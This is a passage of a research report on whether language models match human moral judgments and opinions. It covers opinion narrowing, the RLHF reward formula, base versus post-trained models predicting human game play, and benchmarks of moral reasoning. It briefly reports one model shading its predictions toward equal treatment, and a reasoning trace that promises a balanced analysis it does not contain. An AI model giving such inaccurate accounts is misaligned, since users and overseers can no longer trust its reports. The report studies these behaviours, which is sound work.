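*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an early comparison of moral judgments in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 scenarios from psychological studies. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, which many readers would take to mean that the model judges as people do.

According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a team led by the communication researcher Matthew Grizzard compared ratings of 60 situations from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings from 940 people. The correlations were again high, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models' ratings clearly differed from the human average. As in the invented table, the models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

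The models also gave many situations identical ratings. One used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. A mean over hundreds of people can fall between the points of a scale, and a single rating usually can't. Averaging may therefore explain part of the difference, but it would not explain why the models erred toward the extremes.

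A high correlation still shows that a model ranks acts much as people do. That is enough for some purposes, such as picking out the worst of several options, but not for replacing human participants in research or deciding how severely to respond to a minor wrong.

Newer models don't necessarily match people's moral judgments more closely. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models with people on nine preferences, such as saving more lives rather than fewer, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The closest model, a version of GPT-4, was at a distance of 0.6 from human judgments. Most of the later GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0.

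### Narrower than people

Opinions vary within every group, and models that play members of a group tend to lose this variation. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. In one condition, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of each group. In the other, it directly stated what percentage of the group would give each answer.

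The role-played respondents' answers were much too alike, with a standard deviation on average 0.423 below that of the real respondents. When the model stated percentages instead, the standard deviation was only 0.042 too high, and the overall distribution was closer to the human one in 77 percent of cases. Gong and colleagues note that the survey came out before the model's training ended, so its training data might have included summaries of the results. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can hold fairly accurate information about the range of opinion in a group but fail to reproduce that range when role-playing its members.

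Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same split in post-trained models. When three such models played respondents to Pew's economic questions, their answers were further from the public's than an even spread across the options would have been. The total variation distance was 0.37 to 0.46 for the models and 0.27 for the even spread. Their base versions scored 0.25 to 0.27, hardly better than an even spread, though they did better on a measure that accounted for how far apart the options were. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size. So a post-trained model can exaggerate disagreement between groups while understating disagreement within them.

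Models show a similar narrowing when they give moral advice. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They reworded the posts, because models train on Reddit, and kept only those that a model no longer recognized as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

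The GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and the Claude models' share differed by 28. Pooling the verdicts of ten models from different developers reduced the gap only to 22 points, which suggests that the models tend to err in the same direction. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap for the GPT models rose to 34 points, and models mostly settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

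Some of this decline comes from the measure itself. A model that always gives the majority verdict is off by 5 points when 95 percent of people agree and by 45 points when 55 percent do. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models give uniform verdicts where people differ than that they misjudge hard cases. That uniformity still matters for people seeking advice, because they may hear only one side of a dilemma on which people disagree, however often they ask.

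Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons behind the verdicts into 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, four times its share among people. Models neglected inclusivity and child welfare, among other values.

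Models can give a wider range of reasons than they usually do. When Russo and colleagues prompted them with values drawn from people's own explanations, the match with human judgments improved by 64 percent. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked three leading models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and the lists covered 84 to 89 percent of the content of philosophers' lists. The narrowness seems to lie mainly in which considerations models raise by default.

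### Where the skew comes from

A model can learn only from writing that its developer has collected. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) notes that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate or to use the internet, and that their writing is harder for AI companies to obtain. A farmer who has never posted anything may appear in the training data only through other people's descriptions of farmers.

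English is also overrepresented, making up most of the pretraining data for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that plentiful English and Spanish text may explain the high scores for the United States, Canada and Chile. But the amount of text in a country's language can't fully explain the scores, because DeepSeek-R1 also came surprisingly close to Slovakia and Mongolia, and it didn't match China closely even though it supports Chinese well.

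Developers then clean the text. To remove harmful passages, they must decide what counts as harmful, and societies disagree about that, as Atari and colleagues point out in discussing efforts to make models inoffensive. Even deleting duplicates could shift the balance of opinions, because an opinion that thousands of sites copied would then count less than it did online. There is little direct evidence of how much these choices change the opinions a model expresses.

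The people who rate outputs are another possible source of the model's American leanings. North Americans supplied most of the ratings for the model in Durmus and colleagues' study, and their demographics roughly matched the US census. However, when the researchers varied the amount of training on human feedback, they found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. That result concerns one developer's models in 2023, but it suggests that much of the skew was there before the raters became involved.

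These explanations are hard to separate because the same countries tend to be rich, well connected and culturally close to the United States. In Atari and colleagues' data, GPT's resemblance to a country correlated at 0.85 with income per person and at 0.69 with internet use. Such correlations can't show which factor causes the resemblance. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different corpora, or with different raters, to find out.

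Gaps in the corpus don't fully explain the narrow range of views in models' output either, since a perfect predictor would reproduce minority views in proportion to their share of the corpus. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that real models concentrate on the dominant patterns in their data, and that post-training narrows them further. If so, views that are rare in the corpus will be even rarer in the models' output.

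### Which "us" a model can match

Averaging opinions across countries can make a model seem to match humanity even if it matches some countries poorly. Suppose 90 percent of people in one country approve of arranged marriage and 10 percent do in another country of the same size. A model that answers "yes" half the time matches the combined population exactly but differs from each country by 40 percentage points. If the countries differ in size, the average also depends on how they are weighted. Counting every country equally gives each citizen of a small country more weight than each citizen of a large one, while counting every person equally lets the most populous countries dominate the average.

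For this reason Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with a simple baseline, the average of human opinion across countries. A country whose opinions lie near the average is easy to match. DeepSeek-R1 scored very well on Chile, for example, but the human average scored even better. Against this baseline, the model matched the United States about as well as expected and some other developed countries better than expected. It did worse than the baseline for most countries, particularly developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. So a model that scores well for nearly everyone can still favor some populations over others.

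National figures also hide differences within countries. A model could match the opinions of the average American but not those of widowed Americans. A claim that a model is aligned with us in the descriptive sense is incomplete without a population, a set of questions, and whether the match is with the typical view or the whole range of views.

A model could also aim to present every view that people seriously hold, instead of matching anyone's average. This aim is called *Overton pluralism*. The uneven proportions would then matter less, because a minority view would only need to appear. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that somebody has to list the views the model is checked against, and that the result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. If nobody involved knows a community well, the list may omit its view, and a model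 that also omits it will still get a perfect score.

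## Does post-training move models from what people do toward what people approve of?

Post-trained models express a narrower range of opinions than people do. The mathematics of preference training suggests this is partly because training shifts probability toward answers that raters reward and away from others that people also give. Experiments on games and psychology tasks show that post-training usually makes models worse at predicting people. It is less clear that post-training moves models toward what people approve of, because base models already lean toward the ideal and researchers use "normative" to mean several different things.

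### How a reward changes the shares

When developers train a model on raters' preferences, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Take that to be the base model, and let B(y) be the probability it gives to answer y. Let Q(y) be the probability after training and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

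average reward − β Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / B(y)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time measuring how far the new model has moved from the base model. The positive number β sets the price of moving. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best possible result is

Q*(y) = B(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of B(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Written in terms of Q*, the quantity to be maximized becomes

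β log Z − β Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / Q*(y)]

Training can't change Z, and the remaining sum is a divergence, which is never below zero. The best choice is therefore Q = Q*, which makes the divergence zero. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

The writers who discussed reading a partner's messages split 70/20/10. If raters like "no", so that it earns a reward of 1 while the other answers earn 0, and β is 0.5, the probability of "no" is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

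| Answer | Base share | Multiplied by | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.70 | 7.39 | 5.17 | 94.5% |
| "yes" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 3.7% |
| "it depends" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.8% |

Dividing each product by their total, 5.47, gives the new shares. "Yes" is still twice as likely as "it depends", but their combined share has fallen from 30 percent to 5.5 percent. The writers' answers have not changed, but the new model predicts them less well. Its cross-entropy on those answers is 1.10 nats, up from 0.80, which is no better than treating the three answers as equally likely.

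The result depends heavily on β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β were 5, "no" would rise only to 74 percent, and if β were 0.1, it would exceed 99.99 percent. With no penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

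The trained model also depends on the probability the base model gave each answer, so it is a compromise between the corpus and the raters. If raters had rewarded "it depends" instead, that answer would have risen from 10 to 45 percent, just ahead of "no" at 43. An answer with zero probability in the base model would stay at zero however much raters liked it.

The reward can also come from software that checks whether an answer is correct. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula applies in that case, although the training methods used in practice only approximate it. The formula therefore predicts a shift toward whatever developers reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models have shifted toward what people approve of.

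### Predicting people in games

Shapira and colleagues tested whether post-training makes models worse at predicting people. They compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on predicting 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with each round. In the persuasion games, a seller who profited from every sale told a buyer about a product's quality. The remaining decisions came from price negotiations and ten-round versions of two standard games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

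The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of play, followed by an unfinished line for the player's decision, and measured the probability the model assigned to each possible decision word. For example, if a model assigned 54 percent to "accept," 36 percent to "reject," and the rest to irrelevant words, its predicted chance of acceptance was 54/90, or 60 percent. The researchers then correlated the predictions with people's actual decisions, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, and recorded which model in the pair had the higher correlation.

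The base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, and it won most of them in every kind of game.

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allow 480 comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues left some out. They excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on decision words, which would make its predictions unreliable, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, the base models still win by 380 to 100, so the direction of the result holds, but the headline ratio falls from nearly ten to one to less than four to one. The base models also didn't predict well in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, where no model of either type reached a correlation of 0.5.

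The base models won regardless of prompt format. In the main comparison, each model received the format it expects, which is a chat layout for post-trained models and plain text for base models. The base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat layout. Telling the models what was wanted also did little to reduce the gap. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models led by 105 to 3 when the models were told to predict what a participant had decided, and by 100 to 6 when the models were told to play selfishly.

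The human players all played against language models or, in the ten-round games, against strategies prepared in advance from GPT-4's play. Most of the games gave the opponent an ordinary name such as "Alice" and did not reveal that it was a machine. In the ten-round games, players knew only that it might be one. The players were therefore probably not reacting to the idea of playing a machine, but they were still reacting to a machine's offers and messages, and games between two people might have gone differently.

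### When the post-trained models win

Post-trained models predicted people better than their base versions did when there was no history to take into account. On 2,416 games that people played only once, the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71 pairs. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, post-trained models led by 62 to 28. They also led in the first round of the longer games, though less decisively, by 61 to 32 in bargaining and 39 to 33 in negotiation. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

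This pattern counts against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge, which would make it worse everywhere. Shapira and colleagues propose that people behave more as game theory predicts when they play a game only once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the one-shot games, the equilibrium correlated with people's choices at 0.62, with the post-trained models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and with the base models' at 0.28. Over many rounds, people build reputations, return favors and take revenge. For example, someone who has received two insulting offers may refuse a third that would have left both players better off.

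Shapira and colleagues attribute the change to raters, who reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers. A model trained on such rewards would expect too little bluffing and retaliation. That is plausible, but the experiment measured closeness to equilibrium, not raters' approval, and the two can conflict. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, though both would do better by cooperating. Raters who reward cooperation would push a model away from that prediction. Textbooks also discuss one-shot games at length, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that post-training may simply reinforce the textbook answer. Post-trained models expect more textbook behavior than their base versions do, but the results don't show how much of the difference comes from raters' approval.

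### Beyond games

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on a much wider range of behavior, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in every domain, especially in reasoning and language tasks. The average loss was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it has grown, rising among Qwen's instruction-following models from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

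The finding that post-training hurts in every domain seems to conflict with the advantage of post-trained models in one-shot games and lotteries. The scoring may explain part of the conflict. Binz and colleagues' measure, like the training penalty, gives much worse scores to overconfident models. Correlation doesn't, so an overconfident model can do badly on their measure and still have a high correlation.

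Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. If post-training only made the most likely response more likely, the model's first guess would be right as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell, so post-training must sometimes change which response is most likely. The reward formula allows for this, as in the example where "it depends" became more likely than "no".

Much of a base model's information about people seems to survive post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can describe how often each answer should occur but do not produce the answers at those rates, and it traces this failure to post-training. This agrees with the survey results, in which models estimated a group's opinions better than they simulated them.

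Further training can also bring a model closer to what people do. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained to fit human choices in an earlier, smaller collection of experiments. On tasks it had not trained on, its fit to human behavior was better by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The effect depends on the target of the training, and few developers of assistants reward a model for reproducing human error.

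### From the average toward the ideal

People themselves mix what is common with what is good. In an experiment with 1,200 participants, researchers showed people numbers of minutes spent on an invented activity called "flubbing", each with a health grade, and asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers shifted from the average toward whichever amounts had the best grades. The best-fitting model multiplied how common each amount was by the exponential of its value and then renormalized, which is the reward formula with β equal to 1.

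In *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024, revised 2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment on language models. They gave GPT-4 a hundred figures for the hours people spent "glubbing", drawn from a distribution with an average of 45, with a grade attached to each. Then they asked it to pick a sample number of hours.

| Hours with the best grades | GPT-4's average pick |
|---|---|
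| Long | 46.7 |
| Short | 36.5 |
| Close to the average | 44.95 |

When asked for the average itself, GPT-4 gave about 45 in all three conditions, so it had not misread the data. Since the hobby doesn't exist, the model also couldn't have been repeating statistics from its corpus. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the invented word, and even when they told the model not to favor the better-graded hours. However, GPT-4's picks fell by more than eight hours when short hours were ideal but rose by less than two when long hours were, a difference the theory doesn't predict.

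Sivaprasad and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. They asked it for the average, for the ideal and, in a separate conversation, simply for the number. In 304 of the 444 usable cases (68 percent), the number it gave in the separate conversation was on the ideal side of the average.

That figure may overstate the pull of the ideal. Suppose four people watch one hour of television a day and a fifth watches eleven. The average is three hours, but a person picked at random will probably watch less. If the ideal is also below three, an answer that faithfully reflected what people do would usually fall on the ideal side of the average. Many everyday quantities are skewed in this way. The glubbing experiment is stronger evidence because its main set of figures came from a symmetrical distribution, which avoids this problem.

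Another weakness of the study's first version is that many of its sampled values are close to 3 whatever the question. The revised paper reprints a table with this problem in an appendix, where the sample for calories eaten in a day is 3.7, although the model's estimate of the average was 2,400. The paper's claim that models' ideals are unrelated to people's, based on a correlation of −0.02, depends on that table and deserves little weight. The glubbing figures and the 304 cases do not depend on the table.

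The study also tested five Llama models in both base and post-trained versions. Post-training strengthened the lean toward the ideal in every pair, for example from 61 to 72 percent of cases in Llama-3-8b and from 73 to 78 percent in Llama-3-70b. But four of the five base models already leaned that way to a statistically significant degree, so the lean begins in pretraining. Writers discuss how much exercise people should get as well as how much they do get, and their guesses about the real amount may lean toward the ideal, so a model that predicts writers well would lean the same way. Such a model might be wrong about what people do even though it closely matches what they say.

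Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its estimate was on the ideal side of the average, which usually meant a faster recovery. A hospital that planned discharges around such estimates would send some patients home too soon.

### Asked to predict and asked to decide

The shift would do less harm if models kept their predictions separate from their recommendations. Bhargava and colleagues tested whether they do by asking models what was likely and what should happen for 697 equally qualified pairs in six areas, including hiring, housing and criminal justice. They took equal treatment as the normative answer. A model's separation score is the share of pairs it treats equally when deciding, minus the share it treats equally when predicting.

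Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.55. On average across the six areas, it treated the two people equally in 79 percent of its decisions but in only about 24 percent of its predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, mainly because it treated the two people equally in nearly all of its predictions. Where they differed in race, it predicted different outcomes in 2 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for Opus 4.6. In effect, when asked what was likely, GPT-5.5 gave an answer that suited the world many people want. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that declining to predict may sometimes be reasonable caution.

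Some of the difference between models comes from how the questions were asked. In hiring and housing, the decision prompt told the model to select one person, so a model could score as treating people equally only by refusing. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.02. Removing a single cue word such as "likely" or "should" from a simplified prompt moved some scores by as much as 0.46. When forced to choose, all six models also favored whoever was named first, and the main test always named the member of the more privileged group first. Averaged over both orders, the models' hiring choices leaned toward the less privileged applicant.

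The benchmark shows that post-trained models can differ greatly in how much a norm of equal treatment affects their predictions. It includes no base models, so it can't show whether post-training created the separation in Claude or removed it in GPT-5.5. The score also doesn't measure whether the predictions were correct.

### Predicting people and behaving acceptably

For a single request, a model can't both match people's answers and favor the ones raters approve of, unless raters like all of people's answers equally. Under the reward formula, if the base model matched people perfectly, post-training raises the cross-entropy by exactly log Z − r̄/β, where r̄ is the average reward of people's answers. In the example of the partner's messages, the increase is 1.70 − 0.70/0.5 = 0.30 nats, from 0.80 to 1.10.

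This trade-off applies only within a single request, though. Developers could reward accurate prediction when a user asks what people will do, and good advice when a user asks what to do. The Claude models' separation scores suggest that a model can treat the two requests differently. But in the games, telling post-trained models to predict a participant barely narrowed the gap, so the problem is far from solved. Predicting how often a particular bargainer will turn down a low offer is also harder than knowing that employers discriminate.

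The choice of model therefore depends on the job. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for simulating long interactions and post-trained models for one-off choices. They warn that researchers who use assistants to simulate voters or consumers may be studying idealized people. But base models are harder to work with. In the game experiments, some prompt changes, such as replacing the structured line with "Answer:", cut the probability on decision words from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. Most users also want help, and a model that reproduced the full range of human replies would sometimes insult them.

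### What "normative" means in these studies

Each study compares what people do with a different standard of behavior, and meeting one of these standards is not the same as being justified.

| Study | Standard | Why meeting it doesn't make an act justified |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, as a measure | Nash equilibrium | It can require mutual betrayal that leaves both players worse off. |
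| Shapira and colleagues, as an explanation | Raters' approval | Raters can approve of flattery or share a prejudice. |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | The ideal a model states, or the grades in the prompt | The researchers could reverse the ideal amount of glubbing by reversing the grades. |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Equal treatment of equally qualified people | Some theories of justice favor the disadvantaged person in a tie. |

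Post-training relies most directly on raters' approval, which is a fact about people. "Seven of ten raters preferred the gentler reply" is a descriptive statement, like any survey result. A model that has learned to produce the gentler reply is descriptively aligned with those raters' approval, just as its base version was descriptively aligned with what people wrote. The change may well be an improvement, since people often approve of better conduct than they practice. But the model is still aligned with a fact about people, and whether their approval can justify a target for AI is a separate question.

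It is not always clear whose approval a reward represents. In early projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another in 68 to 72 percent of cases and with the researchers in 63 to 77 percent. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule any rating they dislike. They may provide evidence about facts, such as whether an answer is true, or about what their community finds offensive. Or they may have authority, so that their decisions count because of whom they represent, somewhat as a legislature's do.

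How to treat disagreement among raters depends on their role. Suppose six raters in ten find a joke offensive. If their job is to apply the company's policy, the other four are probably mistaken, and it makes sense to record a single verdict. But a single verdict would hide the split, which is the relevant finding if the raters are there to show what the community thinks. For raters to have authority, the conditions are stricter. Coyne argues that a lone rater has none, and that a group could acquire it only if it was a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions. According to Korbak and colleagues, most of the early studies recruited their crowdworkers only in the United States, or only there and in Southeast Asia.

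## How can one tell whether a model applies a norm or only reproduces it?

Raters see a model's answer but not how the model arrived at it. Suppose a store refunds a shopper twice by mistake, and a chatbot advises the shopper to return the extra money. The advice might come from considering whose money it is, or from the many advice columns in the training data that tell people to give such money back. Raters would reward the advice equally in either case. The two processes can produce different advice only in cases that the columns don't cover.

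### Moral performance and moral competence

A paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, published in February 2026, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that a model can perform well without understanding. He was objecting to some researchers' conclusion that models have moral expertise, which followed studies finding that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column.

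*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in particular situations. Performance can fall short of competence, as when a tired speaker makes slips. With language models, the worry is instead that good performance may have little competence behind it. The same paper points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Most tests use a weaker definition, which requires only that a model's verdicts depend on the right features of a case.

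Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle to such tests the facsimile problem. A correct moral answer may come from reasoning about the problem or from reproducing patterns in the training data, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. This differs from the objection about the actor who can play saint or villain, because a model could have one steady, decent character and still only reproduce those patterns. The problem matters most in unfamiliar, high-stakes cases, such as allocating organs for transplant. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people rely on it.

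### When the familiar verdict no longer fits

Tests written for people work badly on models, because the models were trained on the tests and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial questions, which are new cases designed to mislead a model that relies on resemblance to cases in its training data.

One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. Such a case could arise if an infertile man's father donated sperm and a clinic used it to inseminate the man's wife. The man would raise the child as his own, but genetically he would be the child's half-brother. A description of this case shares many words with discussions of incest, which nearly always condemn it. Yet the usual grounds for condemnation are missing, since no relatives have sex and the egg and sperm come from unrelated people. A model's response could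 still reasonably include questions about whether the family had pressured the wife, or what the child would learn. But if the model condemned the arrangement as incest, it would be reproducing the judgment that usually accompanies these words without applying the reasons for it.

*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford University teaching slides, turns the donation case into a pair. One version involves secrecy and intercourse, and the other involves a licensed clinic and everyone's full consent. The slides compare such pairs to two chess positions that look almost identical but differ by one pawn move, which changes which tactics work.

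A model could get a single case right by luck, so Haas and colleagues want testers to vary many details, some morally relevant and some not. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but less so if the deception protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should also vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they were asked for a short reply or given multiple choices. Cultures also disagree about which details are relevant, and no test design can remove that difficulty. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing it may take an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

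*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging the model's argument one step at a time. If the model argues that a policy will cause harm, for instance, the tester might ask how likely the harm is and what would prevent it. A model that only copied the argument should be unable to defend it. But a model trained on many debates has also been trained on the standard replies, so the questions need to be about details of the specific case.

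### Shared values relabeled as norms

Most existing tests only compare a model's verdicts with a supposed ground truth, typically human judgments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, found this in most of the 69 papers they reviewed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains the weakness of this approach by analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would be a poor mathematician, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

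In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that researchers measure shared values and then relabel the result as skill in applying norms. They separate two tasks. The *value problem*, which concerns what this report calls descriptive alignment, is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that a member of a population π would give judgment j on a moral question q. The *norm problem* is to produce a judgment together with a justification that follows validly from the principles of some moral theory and the relevant features of the case. A model can match the population's judgments without giving a valid argument, or argue validly from a theory that most of the population rejects.

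Many benchmarks rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. A questionnaire based on it can show that a respondent cares about harm, but not how they would answer most hard moral questions. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for the organs. A simple utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist all care about harm, but they reason differently about this case. The utilitarian adds up the harms and favors the killing, the Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total, and the virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate surgeon would do.

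Kierans and colleagues' main example is the LLM Ethics Benchmark (Jiao et al., 2025). Jiao and colleagues define moral reasoning as identifying dilemmas, weighing considerations and applying principles, but their benchmark scores models by their patterns of moral concern. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can reason morally in the sense they define.

The charge is fair, though it applies more to the label than to the data. Where nearly everyone agrees, a match with human judgment is decent evidence that a verdict is acceptable. The proposed replacement also has a gap, because a student can derive a verdict from Kant's principles without accepting or following them. A model could also recite such a derivation, since its training text includes textbook examples.

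### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning and leaves the verdict open. Its makers recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. A criterion might require the answer to consider a particular person's interests, or penalize it for recommending something illegal. A separate language model then checked which criteria each model's reasoning trace met. (A trace is the working a model writes before its answer.)

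On average across 14 models, the traces met 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 percent of those about logical process, which cover the weighing of conflicting considerations. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who relied on the tutor might think less independently and so play worse in an upcoming tournament. Scores on the benchmark barely correlated with scores in mathematics or coding.

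There are several reasons not to read 47.9 percent as a measure of how well models reason. For closed models, the traces were mostly summaries of the models' actual reasoning. In three of the model families, the smallest model scored highest, apparently because small models spell out more steps. One trace from Claude Opus 4.1 noted that it should give a balanced analysis but did not contain one. When some human experts tried to write good analyses of about 500 words, they averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

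Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underestimates models. The leading models that included most of the philosophers' points in their lists of considerations met only 68 to 72 percent of the same criteria, by weight, when they answered the dilemmas instead. A good answer doesn't mention everything its author knows is relevant. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

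But small models did nearly as well at listing. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, covered 81 percent of the philosophers' points when listing, compared with 54 percent in its ordinary answers. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 percent when listing. Since such a small model can produce these lists, the task may require little more than training on many discussions of similar dilemmas. Long lists also include more of the philosophers' points than short ones. The experiment is good evidence that models have moral knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can weigh it. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish having the considerations from organizing them into a sound argument.

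A test published in July 2026 shows how easily a low score can mislead. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories and asked models to supply the missing conclusion or premises. One sample prompt starts with the claim that, if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed a lifetime of pleasant illusions. It adds that refusing is not irrational, because friendship and knowledge have value of their own. The model should conclude that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

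Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of a model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of correct claims that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores looked poor, but the researchers read one model's working and found that the scoring method was partly responsible. Models often listed several possible conclusions when the answer key had one. A model that offers four conclusions, including the right one, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Models also lost points for splitting one correct claim into two correct halves.

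The researchers then tried other formats and instructions on five newer models, such as telling a model how many premises to find or explaining what counts as a conclusion. Under the best conditions for each model, scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.68, but this range overstates their performance because the researchers picked those conditions after seeing the results. A single set of instructions for all five models raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58. Format therefore explains part of the apparent weakness, though without a human baseline it is unclear what a good score would be.

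Removing the source passage barely lowered the scores on finding conclusions and often raised them, which suggests that the models already knew these well-known arguments. The test was meant to measure reasoning about norms, but it partly measured memory, so it does not avoid the facsimile problem.

### Noticing what matters

The writer of a published dilemma has already cut the irrelevant details, and words such as "steal" and "lie" show what is at stake. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much models depend on this help.

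In one study, six models and a group of lay people answered 12 published vignettes. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers on five questions, such as which answer better identified the morally important features. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any question, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

For the other experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new vignettes, with irrelevant details left in and morally loaded words taken out. This time three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model) did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the features that mattered. The other three did about as well as lay people.

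To see the size of the effect, one can turn the results into chances of winning a comparison. The statistical model behind them gives each source of answers a skill score, and a source whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.14 ahead of lay people on the published vignettes and 0.35 behind on the new ones, so its chance of beating a lay person's answer fell from about 53 percent to 41 percent. The drop is moderate, and these models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also chose the best of several lay answers for each vignette.

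Professional philosophers also answered the new vignettes and did no better than lay people on any question. Philosophical training may not help people notice what matters. Alternatively, lay raters may be unable to recognize a better moral analysis, which would make their ratings of the models less informative too.

### The same choice in other words

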